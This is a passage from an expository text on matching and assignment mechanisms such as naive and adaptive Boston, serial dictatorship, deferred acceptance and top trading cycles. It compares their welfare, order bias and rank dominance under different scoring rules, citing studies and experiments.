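Two profiles show how the mechanisms differ. In the first, agent 1 ranks the items a, b, c; agent 2 ranks them a, c, b; and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Agents 1 and 2 both want a. If agent 2 doesn't get it, c is still available as a second choice, but agent 1's second choice, b, is agent 3's favourite. Yankee Swap with trading gives a to agent 1 whatever the order, for a total of 5 Borda points. Under Naive Boston, a tie-break determines who gets a. If agent 2 wins, agent 1 gets its last choice and the total is 4.

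In the second profile, agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Naive Boston gives two agents their first choice and one their last. Yankee Swap with trading gives one agent their first choice and the other two their second. Both assignments score 4 Borda points. Naive Boston scores higher under 1-approval (2 to 1), and Yankee Swap scores higher under 2-approval (3 to 2).

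The order of the mechanisms can also change with the number of agents. Lo and Wilson drew 10,000 random profiles for each of several larger numbers of agents. With 50 agents, Borda efficiency was 0.989 for Yankee Swap with trading, 0.980 for probabilistic serial, 0.968 for naive Boston and 0.963 for random serial dictatorship. Probabilistic serial trails naive Boston with four agents but is ahead of it from ten agents on.

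These percentages depend on how many points last place gets, as does a winner's percentage lead in a vote. Lo and Wilson give a last choice 1 point instead of 0, which makes the percentage differences between mechanisms smaller.

### Worst cases

Averages over random profiles don't measure how badly a mechanism can do on a particular profile. Under Borda points, serial dictatorship always achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare. Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011) give a short argument for this in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*. The points are scaled so that the ith choice is worth 1 − (i − 1)/n. When the agent in position t chooses, only t − 1 items have been taken, so the agent gets their tth choice or better, worth at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. The total over all agents is therefore at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half of n, the most any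 assignment can be worth.

Choosing the order at random improves the guarantee. Bhalgat and colleagues prove that random serial dictatorship always achieves at least 52.6% of the optimum in expectation, and that on some profiles it achieves no more than about two-thirds. For probabilistic serial, the guarantee is about 66%. Typical results in Lo and Wilson's experiments are far better, above 93%.

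The guarantee relies on Borda scores falling by the same amount from each rank to the next. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014) analyses random serial dictatorship when utilities can fall unevenly, and finds that the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of agents.

A shortfall of this size can occur under 1-approval, which counts only first choices. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents each have a different favourite among the items b₁ to b₁₀₀, and the other 9,900 all rank a first, followed by b₁, b₂ and so on. An assignment can give 101 agents their first choice. Under random serial dictatorship, one of the 9,900 takes a, and the others in that group start taking b₁, b₂ and so on. These items are all gone after about 101 agents have chosen, when hardly any of the agents who rank them first have had a turn. On average, only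 about 1.5 agents get their first choice. Naive Boston would give 101 agents their first choice if everyone reported truthfully, but random serial dictatorship still guarantees more than half of the optimal Borda welfare.

### When agents misreport

All the comparisons so far assume truthful reports. This favours the Boston mechanisms, because under them a pupil who ranks an oversubscribed school first risks losing a safe second choice. Deferred acceptance and serial dictatorship carry no such risk, since a pupil can never gain by misreporting. Mennle and Seuken find that ranking the mechanisms by welfare under truthful reports (naive Boston, then adaptive Boston, then deferred acceptance) reverses their ranking by incentives to be truthful.

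In the four-pupil example, pupil 1 gets their last choice under naive Boston but can take b from pupil 4 by naming it first. If pupil 4 responds by naming c first, pupil 3 can also name c first and win it on priority. Pupil 4 then goes to d, and nobody can do better by changing their list. The result is the deferred acceptance assignment, which scores 7 Borda points and gives one pupil their first choice, compared with 8 points and two pupils under naive Boston.

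This follows from a theorem that Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 2006. When everyone knows all the preferences and priorities, the equilibrium outcomes of naive Boston are exactly the stable assignments, in which no pupil prefers a school that has given a seat to someone with lower priority. With one common priority order, only the serial dictatorship assignment is stable. In Pritchard and Wilson's setting, then, naive Boston's 1-approval welfare would fall from 0.632 to 0.500 in equilibrium, and its lead on every other measure would disappear too.

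With a separate random priority order at each school, the share of pupils who get their first choice falls more steeply. In the 2025 paper, Ortega proved that this share goes to zero in every equilibrium of naive Boston as the market grows. Deferred acceptance gives every pupil the best school they can get in any stable assignment, so none of these equilibria can do better. Under deferred acceptance, each school receives about log n applications, so a pupil's chance of having the highest priority among the applicants to their first choice is about 1/log n.

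Average rank depends on which equilibrium arises. With 1,000 pupils and 1,000 schools, it is about 7 when everyone is truthful and also in the best equilibrium, but about 145 in the worst. Even normalized Borda welfare falls from 0.994 in the best equilibrium to 0.856 in the worst.

Ortega's model assumes that pupils know far more than real families do. Ortega acknowledges that when preferences are private, the theorem on equilibrium outcomes no longer applies and the effect on efficiency is ambiguous.

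In a laboratory experiment, naive Boston did better than this theory suggests. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) had groups of seven participants compete for six seats, with and without a later appeals stage. The experimenters assigned the participants' preferences, so they could measure the true rank of each result. Naive Boston gave better average ranks than deferred acceptance in every version, by 0.41 places without appeals and 0.68 under strict appeals. Counting a participant without a seat as having rank 4, as these averages do, is also a choice of points, and a heavier penalty would change the averages.

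Evidence from real school systems is mixed. According to the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), studies that estimate families' preferences from the lists they submit generally find higher average welfare under naive Boston. One reason is that it tends to give seats to the applicants who value them most.

Neither Borda points nor k-approval points can measure this advantage. Suppose three pupils all rank the schools a, b, c and value a at 1 and c at 0. Pupils 1 and 2 value b at 0.2, and pupil 3 values it at 0.9. With a random tie-break, deferred acceptance gives each pupil an equal chance at each school, for a total expected utility of 1.43. Under naive Boston, pupil 3 does best to name b first and is certain to get it, while pupils 1 and 2 name a first and each have an even chance of getting it. Total expected utility rises to 1.9, and all three pupils are better off. But every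 assignment gives one pupil a first choice, one a second and one a third, so the points total is the same under both mechanisms.

The advantage depends on pupils judging their chances correctly. The survey also covers studies that allow for mistakes, some using survey data on applicants' beliefs about their chances. Accounting for mistaken beliefs can reverse the result, so that switching from naive Boston to deferred acceptance would raise average welfare. In Amsterdam, allowing for applicants' strategic mistakes reversed the ranking in the same way.

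## Equal treatment in assignment mechanisms

Average welfare doesn't show which agents get the good places. Serial dictatorship and the Boston mechanisms both use an order of the agents, and those near the front can expect better results. When New York City considered using one lottery for all its schools, a policy maker objected on behalf of the children at the end of the line. *Balanced House Allocation* (Long and Velez, 2021) quotes the official's report that people thought "the only fair approach was to do multiple runs".

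Their example has three students, Ann, Bob and Charlie, who choose offices in that order. Ann always gets her first choice, and Bob never gets his last. Under impartial culture, Bob gets his first choice with probability 2/3 and his second with probability 1/3, while Charlie, who takes the remaining office, is equally likely to get his first, second or third choice.

### Order bias

Freeman, Pritchard and Wilson (2021), in *Order Symmetry*, introduced a way to measure such an advantage. Let u(j) be the points for a jth choice, and let U(p) be the expected points of the agent in position p, averaged over all profiles under impartial culture. With n agents and n items,

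order bias = (largest gap between any U(p) and U(q)) / (u(1) − u(n))

The result is 0 if all positions have the same expected points, and it can't exceed 1. Because of the division, rescaling the points or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the result.

With Borda points of 2, 1 and 0, Ann expects 2 points and Charlie 1, so the order bias is 1/2. It is 2/3 under 1-approval and 1/3 under 2-approval. Both Boston mechanisms reduce the gap. Under either one, Charlie gets his first choice whenever neither Ann nor Bob ranks it first, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. He gets his second choice with probability 5/18 and his third with the same probability.

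| Three agents | 1-approval | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Naive or adaptive Boston | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Under all three mechanisms, the largest gap in expected score is between the first agent and the last. Pritchard and Wilson prove this by comparing two agents who are adjacent in the order. Suppose these two agents swap rankings and everyone else's stay the same. The later agent then gets an item no higher on the swapped ranking than the earlier agent did. Under impartial culture the new profile is as likely as the original, so the later position can't have a higher expected score. The first agent always gets their first choice, so order bias is the last agent's expected shortfall from a perfect score.

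In serial dictatorship, the first n − 1 agents choose without regard to the last agent's ranking, so the remaining item is equally likely to be in any of the n places on it. The last agent therefore gets one of their top k choices with probability k/n, and the order bias under k-approval is 1 − k/n. Normalized Borda scores run in equal steps from 1 to 0, so they average 1/2, and the order bias under Borda is 1/2 for any n.

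### The same queue under two sets of points

In a large market, the 3-approval order bias of serial dictatorship is close to 1, twice its Borda order bias. Under Borda scoring, only a handful of agents at the end of the queue lose much from their position, while under 3-approval the losses extend much further up. With 10,000 agents, the agent 100th from the end has about a 3% chance of a top-three choice but an expected Borda score of 0.99. The expected Borda score is 0.91 for the agent tenth from the end and 0.67 for the agent second from the end.

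In a large market under naive Boston, the last agent gets the item they bid for in a round only if it is still free after everyone else has bid. The shares of items still free after the first three rounds are 0.368, 0.255 and 0.197. The last agent therefore misses their first choice with probability 0.632, both of their top two with probability 0.632 × 0.745 = 0.471, and all of their top three with probability 0.471 × 0.803 = 0.378. These probabilities equal the order bias under 1-, 2- and 3-approval.

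Adaptive Boston treats the last agent the same as naive Boston does in the first round, and worse in the second. To get their second choice in round 2, the last agent needs that item to survive the first round (probability 0.368) and to attract no other bid in the second (also 0.368). The chance of no other bid is 0.692 under naive Boston, because many rivals bid on items that are already gone.

| Order bias in very large markets | 1-approval | 2-approval | 3-approval | Normalized Borda |
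|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Boston | 0.632 | 0.471 | 0.378 | 0 |
| Adaptive Boston | 0.632 | 0.547 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Borda values for the Boston mechanisms are zero because even the last agent is likely to get one of their first few choices, and in a large market those are all worth nearly 1.

Borda and k-approval rank the mechanisms in nearly the same order of fairness. Both put serial dictatorship last, and both put naive Boston level with or ahead of adaptive Boston. But they differ on how fair the Boston mechanisms are. Under Borda, these mechanisms are perfectly fair in the limit. Under 3-approval, they are substantially unequal, because the first agent is certain of a top-three choice and the last has only a 62% chance of one.

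Pritchard and Wilson call the order bias of the Boston mechanisms "still rather large" and suggest a different mechanism if this kind of fairness matters. That advice depends on using k-approval with a small k. Continuing their calculation to k = 10 gives naive Boston an order bias of 0.16. A small k is more suitable if agents find only a few items acceptable. Borda is more suitable if agents barely mind the difference between a first and a tenth choice among thousands, but the Borda order bias of zero is a result for the limit as the number of agents grows. With three agents, it is 0.42.

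### Order symmetry and top trading cycles

Some mechanisms have no order bias under any scoring rule. Freeman and colleagues call a mechanism order symmetric if all agents have the same chance of getting their first choice, the same chance of getting their second, and so on. These chances depend on the probability distribution assumed over profiles, such as impartial culture. An agent's expected points depend only on these chances, so an order symmetric mechanism has zero order bias under any score vector. Zero order bias under Borda points alone does not imply order symmetry, because an agent who always gets their second choice of three has the same expected Borda score as one who gets their first or third with equal chances.

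The best-known order-symmetric mechanism is top trading cycles. The organizer gives each agent one item before seeing any rankings. Every agent then points to the owner of their favourite item. Following the arrows from owner to owner must eventually lead back to somebody already visited, which gives a cycle. The agents in a cycle each take their favourite item and leave. An agent who points to themselves keeps their own item. The rest repeat the procedure with the remaining items.

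In the four-pupil example, suppose pupils 1, 2, 3 and 4 start with schools d, b, c and a. Pupils 1, 2 and 3 all point to pupil 4, who owns a, and pupil 4 points to pupil 2, who owns b. Pupils 2 and 4 swap and both get their first choice. Pupils 1 and 3 both prefer c to d, but pupil 3 owns c and keeps it, so pupil 1 stays at d. The naive Boston assignment is the same, and it scores 8 Borda points.

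The smallest case shows why trading treats people more equally than queuing. Ann and Bob each rank two items, x and y, and the four possible profiles are equally likely. Under serial dictatorship with Ann first, she gets her first choice in all four profiles and Bob gets his in two. Under top trading cycles, Ann starts with x and Bob with y. If both want x, Ann keeps it, and if both want y, Bob keeps it. In the other two profiles, both get their first choice, by trading or by keeping what they have. Each therefore gets their first choice in three of the four profiles.

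Long and Velez prove the general case by pairing up profiles. For two agents, i and j, who start with items x and y, they turn each profile into a partner profile by swapping the two agents' rankings and then swapping x and y on everyone's list. Agent i is then in j's original position, with x and y renamed, so if j got their fourth choice in the original profile, i gets their fourth choice in the partner profile. Each profile has exactly one partner and all profiles are equally likely, so i and j have the same chance of every rank. The argument fails for serial dictatorship because an agent's advantage comes from their place in the queue, which doesn't change when items are renamed.

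Equal treatment does not lower average welfare compared with serial dictatorship. Long and Velez cite the theorem that top trading cycles with randomly assigned starting items gives every possible assignment the same probability as serial dictatorship with a random order does. Under impartial culture, average welfare does not depend on which starting items or which order the lottery picks, so the two mechanisms have the same expected welfare whatever points each rank earns. With three agents, Ann, Bob and Charlie each have a 2/3 chance of their first choice under top trading cycles, while serial dictatorship gives them chances of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

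In a large market, top trading cycles gives fewer agents their first choice than naive Boston does. Every agent has a 50% chance under top trading cycles, compared with an average of 63% under naive Boston, where the chance falls from 100% for the first agent in the order to 37% for the last. Roughly the first 69% of agents have a better chance under naive Boston, and the rest have a worse one. Naive Boston loses some of its advantage if agents misreport their preferences, whereas no agent can gain by misreporting under top trading cycles.

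### Why not just draw the queue by lot?

Random serial dictatorship, in which a lottery decides the order in which people choose, also treats everyone equally before the draw. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, describe it as efficient, fair and incentive-compatible. Order bias measures inequality after the draw, when the order is known but the rankings aren't. Long and Velez argue that this stage matters if an administrator has to announce the procedure, because it is hard to persuade Charlie that a procedure putting him last is fair by telling him that a different draw would have put him first.

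The difference also explains why other statistics don't distinguish top trading cycles from serial dictatorship. According to *Evaluating with Statistics*, anonymous measures, which ignore who gets what, are the same in large markets for a broad class of mechanisms, but this equivalence fails for measures that track individuals. Order bias tracks positions, so it can distinguish the two mechanisms when the share of first choices can't.

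A mechanism can treat agents equally and still be very wasteful. One that ignores the rankings and always gives Ann x, Bob y and Charlie z has zero order bias, since each of them is equally likely to get any rank. Long and Velez, who use the word "balanced" for order symmetry under impartial culture, therefore add two conditions. The mechanism must be efficient, meaning that no other assignment would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that helps at least one member and hurts none. With any number of agents other than three, the only mechanism that meets all three conditions is top trading cycles in which each agent starts with one item.

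With exactly three agents there is one more kind of mechanism, in which each agent is the broker of an item and can trade it but has no automatic right to keep it. The mechanism chooses an efficient assignment in which as few brokers as possible get the item they broker. Suppose all three agents rank the items x, y, z, and that Ann brokers x, Bob y and Charlie z. A tie-breaking rule favours Ann because she brokers the most popular item, so she gets y, while Charlie gets x and Bob gets z. Top trading cycles would leave each agent with the item they started with.

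Long and Velez contrast their theorem with Svensson's from 1999, which shows that any efficient, group strategy-proof and neutral mechanism must be a serial dictatorship. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the items makes no difference. Without randomness, then, an organizer who wants efficiency and group strategy-proofness must choose between treating all items alike, which requires having agents choose in a fixed order, and treating all agents alike, which requires giving each agent a claim to a particular item.

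### When agents want the same things

Order bias averages over random rankings, but real agents often agree about which items are best. The Mallows model is a common way to simulate this agreement. It starts from a reference ranking, and other rankings become less likely as they order more pairs of items differently from it. A dispersion parameter between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the probability falls. At 1, all rankings are equally likely, which is called impartial culture, and at 0, every agent has the reference ranking. *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms* (2015) uses the model because fairness is often hard to achieve when agents have similar preferences.

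In Freeman and colleagues' simulations with Mallows preferences, low dispersion makes it much harder to keep order bias low, but the three mechanisms still rank in the same order, as they do for welfare. The extreme case where all agents have the same ranking shows why the bias rises. The first agent then gets the best item and the last agent the worst under all three mechanisms. The order bias is 1 under Borda and under k-approval for every k below n, so the two scoring rules agree and the mechanisms do not differ.

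Correlated preferences can also undermine the order symmetry of top trading cycles. The pairing argument works only if x and y are equally likely to be popular. If everybody knows that x is the best item, whoever starts with x keeps it, which is as good as being first in a queue. Top trading cycles stays order symmetric if the agents agree but nobody knows in advance which items they will favour.

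Organizers who want to keep the Boston mechanism can change the tie-break order between rounds. Pritchard and Wilson suggest reversing it, and Freeman, in an article from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, recommends using different orders at different points. With three agents, reversing the order after the first round lowers naive Boston's Borda order bias from 0.42 to 0.39 but leaves its 1-approval order bias at 0.56, because agents can get their first choices only in the first round. In larger markets the improvement is hard to calculate, since the last agent in the original order may no longer be the worst off.

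DiPilla and Wilson (2021), in *New algorithms for school choice*, simulated a family of 40 algorithms that includes serial dictatorship and both Boston mechanisms, assuming truthful reports. Some of the new algorithms had clearly lower order bias than the classic ones and lost almost no total welfare.

### Unequal results and unequal claims

Agents with equal chances can still get very unequal results. Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2022), in *Rawlsian Assignments*, give the example of housing cooperatives, where families want to avoid an outcome in which some get their favourite flat and others get one far down their list. Order bias doesn't measure this inequality, because it averages each agent's points before comparing agents. Top trading cycles has zero order bias, but it spreads ranks as unevenly as serial dictatorship does. According to results that Pritchard and Wilson cite, the worst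 rank any agent gets under serial dictatorship averages at least n/2 for n agents, which is 5,000 when n is 10,000. A mechanism that maximizes the number of first choices, then the number of second choices and so on, brings the worst rank down to about the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 13 for 10,000 agents.

Order bias also assumes that all agents have equal claims. Schools often give priority to siblings or to pupils who live nearby. A pupil has justified envy if they prefer another school to their own and that school admitted someone with lower priority. With such priorities, an organizer may want a queue that favours some pupils.

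Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, asks which queue produces the least justified envy. Suppose all pupils rank the schools the same way, every such ranking is equally likely, and each school has one seat. A pupil then envies everyone ahead of them in the queue, and the envy is justified if the school the other pupil got gives the envious pupil higher priority. The other pupil is equally likely to have got any of the schools, so the expected number of cases of justified envy is the average number of pairs of pupils that a school's priority list orders differently from the queue. The best queue therefore has the fewest such disagreements, and voting theorists call it the Kemeny ranking. If any of the three assumptions fails, some disagreements count more than others.

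For example, suppose one school ranks the pupils Ann, Bob, Charlie, a second ranks them Ann, Charlie, Bob, and a third ranks them Charlie, Ann, Bob. The queue Ann, Charlie, Bob differs from these rankings on two pairs in total, so it produces 2/3 of a case of justified envy on average. The queue Ann, Bob, Charlie differs on three pairs and produces one case on average.

Top trading cycles can take priorities into account by letting each school point to its highest-priority pupil. Che and Tercieux (2018) show in *Top Trading Cycles in Prioritized Matching* that this advantage fades as the market grows, if preferences and priorities are random. In the limit, top trading cycles produces virtually the same amount of justified envy as random serial dictatorship, which ignores priorities.

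## Verdicts that hold whatever the points

With three or four agents, Yankee Swap with trading has higher Borda welfare than naive Boston, but naive Boston gives more agents their first choice. Which mechanism is better therefore depends on the points. Other comparisons have the same result under every score vector, and a few counts are enough to determine whether a comparison depends on the points.

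One assignment rank dominates another if, for every k, it gives at least as many agents one of their top k choices. The dominance is strict if the number is higher for at least one k.

### Why the counts are enough

Write Tₖ for the count at cutoff k. An assignment's total welfare breaks down over the cutoffs as an option's score in an election does, so for two assignments X and Y,

welfare of X − welfare of Y = (s₁ − s₂) × [T₁(X) − T₁(Y)] + ... + (sₘ₋₁ − sₘ) × [Tₘ₋₁(X) − Tₘ₋₁(Y)]

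As with position dominance between options, X does at least as well as Y under every score vector exactly when X rank dominates Y. Rank dominance is sufficient because no weight in round brackets is negative. It is necessary because if Y led at even one cutoff k, k-approval would favour Y.

With m items, we therefore need to check only m − 1 counts instead of infinitely many score vectors. If the dominance is strict, X also has strictly more Borda welfare, because the Borda count gives every cutoff a positive weight, but the two can still tie under k-approval.

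### Two assignments whose curves cross

Suppose that four agents want four items and that the tie-break order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

| Agent | Ranking | Naive Boston | Serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a (1st) | a (1st) |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | b (1st) | b (1st) |
| 3 | c, d, a, b | c (1st) | d (2nd) |
| 4 | a, c, b, d | d (4th) | c (2nd) |

Naive Boston gives three agents their first choice, while serial dictatorship gives two. But serial dictatorship gives all four agents one of their top two choices, while naive Boston does so for only three. Naive Boston therefore wins under plurality, by 3 points to 2, and serial dictatorship wins under 2-approval, by 4 to 3, and under the Borda count, by 10 to 9.

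The welfare of serial dictatorship minus that of naive Boston is 2s₂ − s₁ − s₄, so serial dictatorship has higher welfare whenever second place is worth more than the average of first and last place. Under Borda points, second place is worth 2 and the average is 1.5. Under Nauru's points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, second place is worth 0.5 and the average is 0.625, so naive Boston has higher welfare, 3.25 to 3. The points for third place don't matter here because nobody gets a third choice.

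### A case of dominance

*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) explains three mechanisms, including deferred acceptance, using an example with four students and four schools that have one seat each. Under deferred acceptance, schools b and c reject student 3, who then applies to a and displaces student 1. Student 1 applies to c and displaces student 4, who applies to a and displaces student 3. Student 3 ends up at d and gains nothing from applying to a, while students 1 and 4 each end up one place further down their lists.

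Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which the economist Kesten proposed in 2010, undoes such losses. In the simplified version that Freer and colleagues use, the organizer runs deferred acceptance and permanently assigns students held by schools that never rejected anyone. The organizer then removes those schools and students and repeats the process with the rest until everyone has a place. In the example, only school d never rejects anyone, so student 3 stays there. Without student 3's application to a, student 1 gets a and student 4 gets c.

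The rank-minimizing mechanism ignores the schools' priorities. It chooses the assignment with the lowest sum of ranks, breaking ties at random. With complete rankings, minimizing that sum is the same as maximizing Borda welfare.

| Student | Ranking | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, d, b | c (2nd) | a (1st) | d (3rd) |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | b (2nd) | b (2nd) | a (1st) |
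| 3 | b, c, a, d | d (4th) | d (4th) | b (1st) |
| 4 | b, c, a, d | a (3rd) | c (2nd) | c (2nd) |
| First choices | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Top two | | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Top three | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The rank-minimizing assignment rank dominates the other two, and no assignment could beat it at any cutoff. Only a and b are anyone's first choice, so at most two students can get their first choice. Someone has to take d, which nobody ranks in their top two.

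Student 1 still has reason to complain, because moving from the efficiency-adjusted assignment to the rank-minimizing one takes student 1 from a first choice to a third. Student 1 gets d because everyone else ranks it last. Rank dominance therefore does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The move from deferred acceptance to the efficiency-adjusted assignment is a Pareto improvement, since students 1 and 4 gain and the others keep their schools. Mennle and Seuken describe choosing a rank dominant assignment as a "tough decision" for the administrator.

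Rank dominance also relies on each place being worth the same points to every agent, so it can't account for the possibility that student 1 cares far more about the outcome than the other three do.

### What happened when parents chose

Freer and colleagues tested the three mechanisms on 324 parents from the Colchester area in England, 108 for each mechanism. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. The experimenters told each parent what every school was worth to them, from £55 for the best to £2 for the worst, and how many competitors had higher priority at each school. Each parent submitted one complete ranking of the schools. To estimate average results, the experimenters combined submissions from different groups into thousands of artificial markets.

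| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank if everyone were truthful | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average rank with the submitted rankings | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Rank of the worst-off participant | 6.80 | 6.94 | 5.86 |
| Participants with justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |
| Parents who reported truthfully | 26% | 29% | 23% |

The rank-minimizing mechanism kept just under half of its predicted lead over deferred acceptance. The efficiency-adjusted mechanism's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Misreporting helped 6% of parents under the rank-minimizing mechanism and hurt 41%. It helped nobody under the other two, but hurt 13% under deferred acceptance and 27% under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism.

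These averages can't establish rank dominance, since a mechanism can have a better average rank and still give fewer people their first choice. Average rank also counts every step down equally, while under the payments a parent lost £15 by falling from first choice to second and £3 by falling from sixth to seventh.

### Rank efficiency

Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency*, calls an assignment rank efficient if no other assignment strictly rank dominates it. An assignment can be Pareto efficient without being rank efficient. In Featherstone's example, agent 1 ranks a above e, agent 2 a above b, agent 3 b above c, agent 4 c above d, and agent 5 d above e. The other four agents all get their second choices if agent 1 takes a, and their first choices if agent 1 takes e. Both assignments are Pareto efficient, but only the second is rank efficient.

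The same rankings can have several rank efficient assignments. In the crossing example, both assignments are rank efficient. At most three agents can get their first choice there, and whenever three do, someone gets d as a last choice. For everyone to get one of their top two choices, agent 3 must get d and agent 4 must get c, and then at most two agents get their first choice.

Featherstone proved that an assignment is rank efficient exactly when it maximizes total points for some score vector in which each place is worth strictly more than the next. One direction follows from the formula for welfare, because a strictly dominated assignment has a lower total under every such vector. For the other direction, each possible assignment, including lotteries over assignments, can be plotted as a point with one coordinate for each cutoff. These points fill a solid with flat faces. Any undominated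 point lies on the outer boundary, where a flat surface with a positive weight on every cutoff can touch the solid, and those weights give the drops in points between consecutive places. In the crossing example, the serial dictatorship assignment has the highest total under Borda points, and naive Boston's has the highest under Nauru's points.

The points must drop strictly from each rank to the next, because under plurality all assignments with the same number of first choices score equally, even when one dominates another. In the school example, sending students 1, 2, 3 and 4 to c, a, b and d gives two first choices, as many as the rank-minimizing assignment, but student 4 gets their last choice.

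Freer and colleagues call an assignment "rank efficient" only if it has the lowest sum of ranks. By that definition, the naive Boston assignment in the crossing example is not rank efficient, because its ranks add up to 7 and the other assignment's add up to 6. It is rank efficient by Featherstone's definition, under which choosing between the two assignments still requires points.

Sometimes the points have a concrete meaning. Teach for America, a nonprofit that places graduates in struggling US schools, wants as many applicants as possible to accept their assigned region. If each place in a ranking earns points equal to the probability that an applicant accepts a region ranked there, the total is the expected number of acceptances. Before 2011, staff spent about a week looking for swaps that improved the computer's match, though these swaps often left some teachers worse off. Featherstone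 and the economist Al Roth replaced this work with a program that maximizes total points in about 30 seconds.

Featherstone also reports a test on 900 Harvard Business School students' rankings of 11 countries. Maximizing points put over 15% more students (about 120) in a first- or second-choice country than random serial dictatorship did. The points were 100, 80, 50, 35, 15 and so on down to 0.5. The largest drop, 30 points, comes right after second place, so maximizing points gives the most weight to the number of students who get one of their top two choices, which is also how Featherstone measures the gain. The comparison assumes that students ranked the countries truthfully.

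No rank efficient mechanism can rule out profitable misreporting. Suppose agent 1 ranks the items a, d, b, c; agent 2 ranks them a, b, d, c; agent 3 ranks them b, c, d, a; and agent 4 ranks them c, a, b, d. The only rank efficient assignment gives agent 1 its second choice, d, and every other agent its first choice. If agent 1 instead reports a, b, c, d, then d is last in agent 1's reported ranking and third in agent 2's. The only rank efficient assignment then gives d to agent 2 and a, agent 1's true first choice, to agent 1.

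Opportunities to manipulate the rank-minimizing mechanism may be hard to spot. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) proves that the mechanism has no obvious manipulations, where obviousness is judged by comparing the best and worst possible results of misreporting with those of reporting truthfully. Featherstone shows that truthful reporting can be an equilibrium when agents know little about what others want.

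### An average rank that stays constant

Under impartial culture with one seat per school, average rank grows like log n with the usual mechanisms, but the best assignments keep it below Nikzad's fixed limit. In *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, Ortega and Klein (2022) took a tighter limit from earlier mathematical work on assigning jobs to workers at the lowest cost. As the market grows, the average rank under the rank-minimizing mechanism stays between π²/6 (about 1.64) and 2.

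The upper limit of 2 is the average rank when half the students get their first choice, a quarter their second, an eighth their third and so on, since 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2. Ortega and Klein use these shares to describe the mechanism in large markets. If the true average is below 2, the actual shares must be somewhat better.

| Share of agents in very large markets | Top choice | Top two | Top three |
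|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Boston | 0.632 | 0.745 | 0.803 |
| Serial dictatorship | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Rank-minimizing, on Ortega and Klein's shares | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

On these shares, the rank-minimizing mechanism does at least as well as serial dictatorship at every cutoff k. It gives 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the agents one of their top k choices, while serial dictatorship gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), which is never larger because 2ᵏ is never less than k + 1. Naive Boston leads the rank-minimizing mechanism by 13 percentage points at k = 1, but the rank-minimizing mechanism is ahead at k = 2 and leads by 7 points at k = 3.

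Normalizing Borda welfare almost hides the difference. With 10,000 students, an average rank of 2 gives a normalized score of 0.9999, while deferred acceptance scores 0.9991. Ortega and Klein note that an influential result, that all Pareto efficient mechanisms perform alike in large markets, uses normalized payoffs. The equivalence disappears when welfare is measured by ranks.

They also applied the mechanisms to the rankings that 10,131 students submitted for secondary schools in Budapest in 2015. The average rank was 1.48 under the rank-minimizing mechanism, 1.9 under top trading cycles, 2.0 under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism and 2.1 under deferred acceptance. But these averages cover only students who got a place, and the rank-minimizing mechanism left 2,559 students without one, about 50 more than top trading cycles did. If having no place counts as the worst outcome, the rank-minimizing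 mechanism therefore doesn't rank dominate top trading cycles, despite its much better average.

### How often one mechanism dominates another

Mennle and Seuken proved that deferred acceptance never strictly rank dominates naive Boston when pupils report truthfully. Naive Boston gives out as many first choices as possible. If deferred acceptance gives out the same number, those first choices go to the same pupils under both mechanisms, and the argument repeats for second choices among the remaining pupils. So at the first rank where the two results differ, naive Boston gives more pupils that choice.

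Usually neither mechanism rank dominates the other. In Mennle and Seuken's simulations with ten schools and random rankings, one dominated the other in 24% of cases in small markets and in 8% with 1,000 pupils. Mennle and Seuken therefore also measure the rank transition, the last cutoff up to which one mechanism does at least as well as the other.

On the rankings that pupils submitted to Mexico City's high school match in 2014, naive Boston gave more pupils one of their top k choices than deferred acceptance did for every k up to seven, and adaptive Boston did so for every k up to five. Naive Boston gave 134,545 pupils their first choice, compared with 97,103 under deferred acceptance, but left 8,042 more pupils without a place in the main round. For an official who cares only about these two counts, naive Boston is better unless getting a place at all matters more than about 4.7 times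 as much as getting a first choice instead of a lower one.

### What a comparison should report

If a study publishes the number of agents at every rank, including those left without a place, readers can apply any score vector to its results, which a single statistic doesn't allow. Chile breaks ties between applicants with a separate lottery at each school. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* simulates a switch to one lottery for all schools, using the lists of 124,492 applicants. With the single lottery, the share who get their first choice rises from 53.9% to 56.1%, and more applicants also get one of their top two or top three choices. Separate lotteries do slightly better when counting the top four choices or more, and the share of applicants they leave without a place is 0.39 percentage points lower.

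The same study simulates a rule requiring New York City pupils to list at least 15 high school programs. The share with a place rises from 83.7% to 90.0% (about 4,450 more pupils), and the share with a top-three choice falls from 66.6% to 60.5% (about 4,300 fewer). An official who tracked only one of these figures would judge the rule a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which figure it was.

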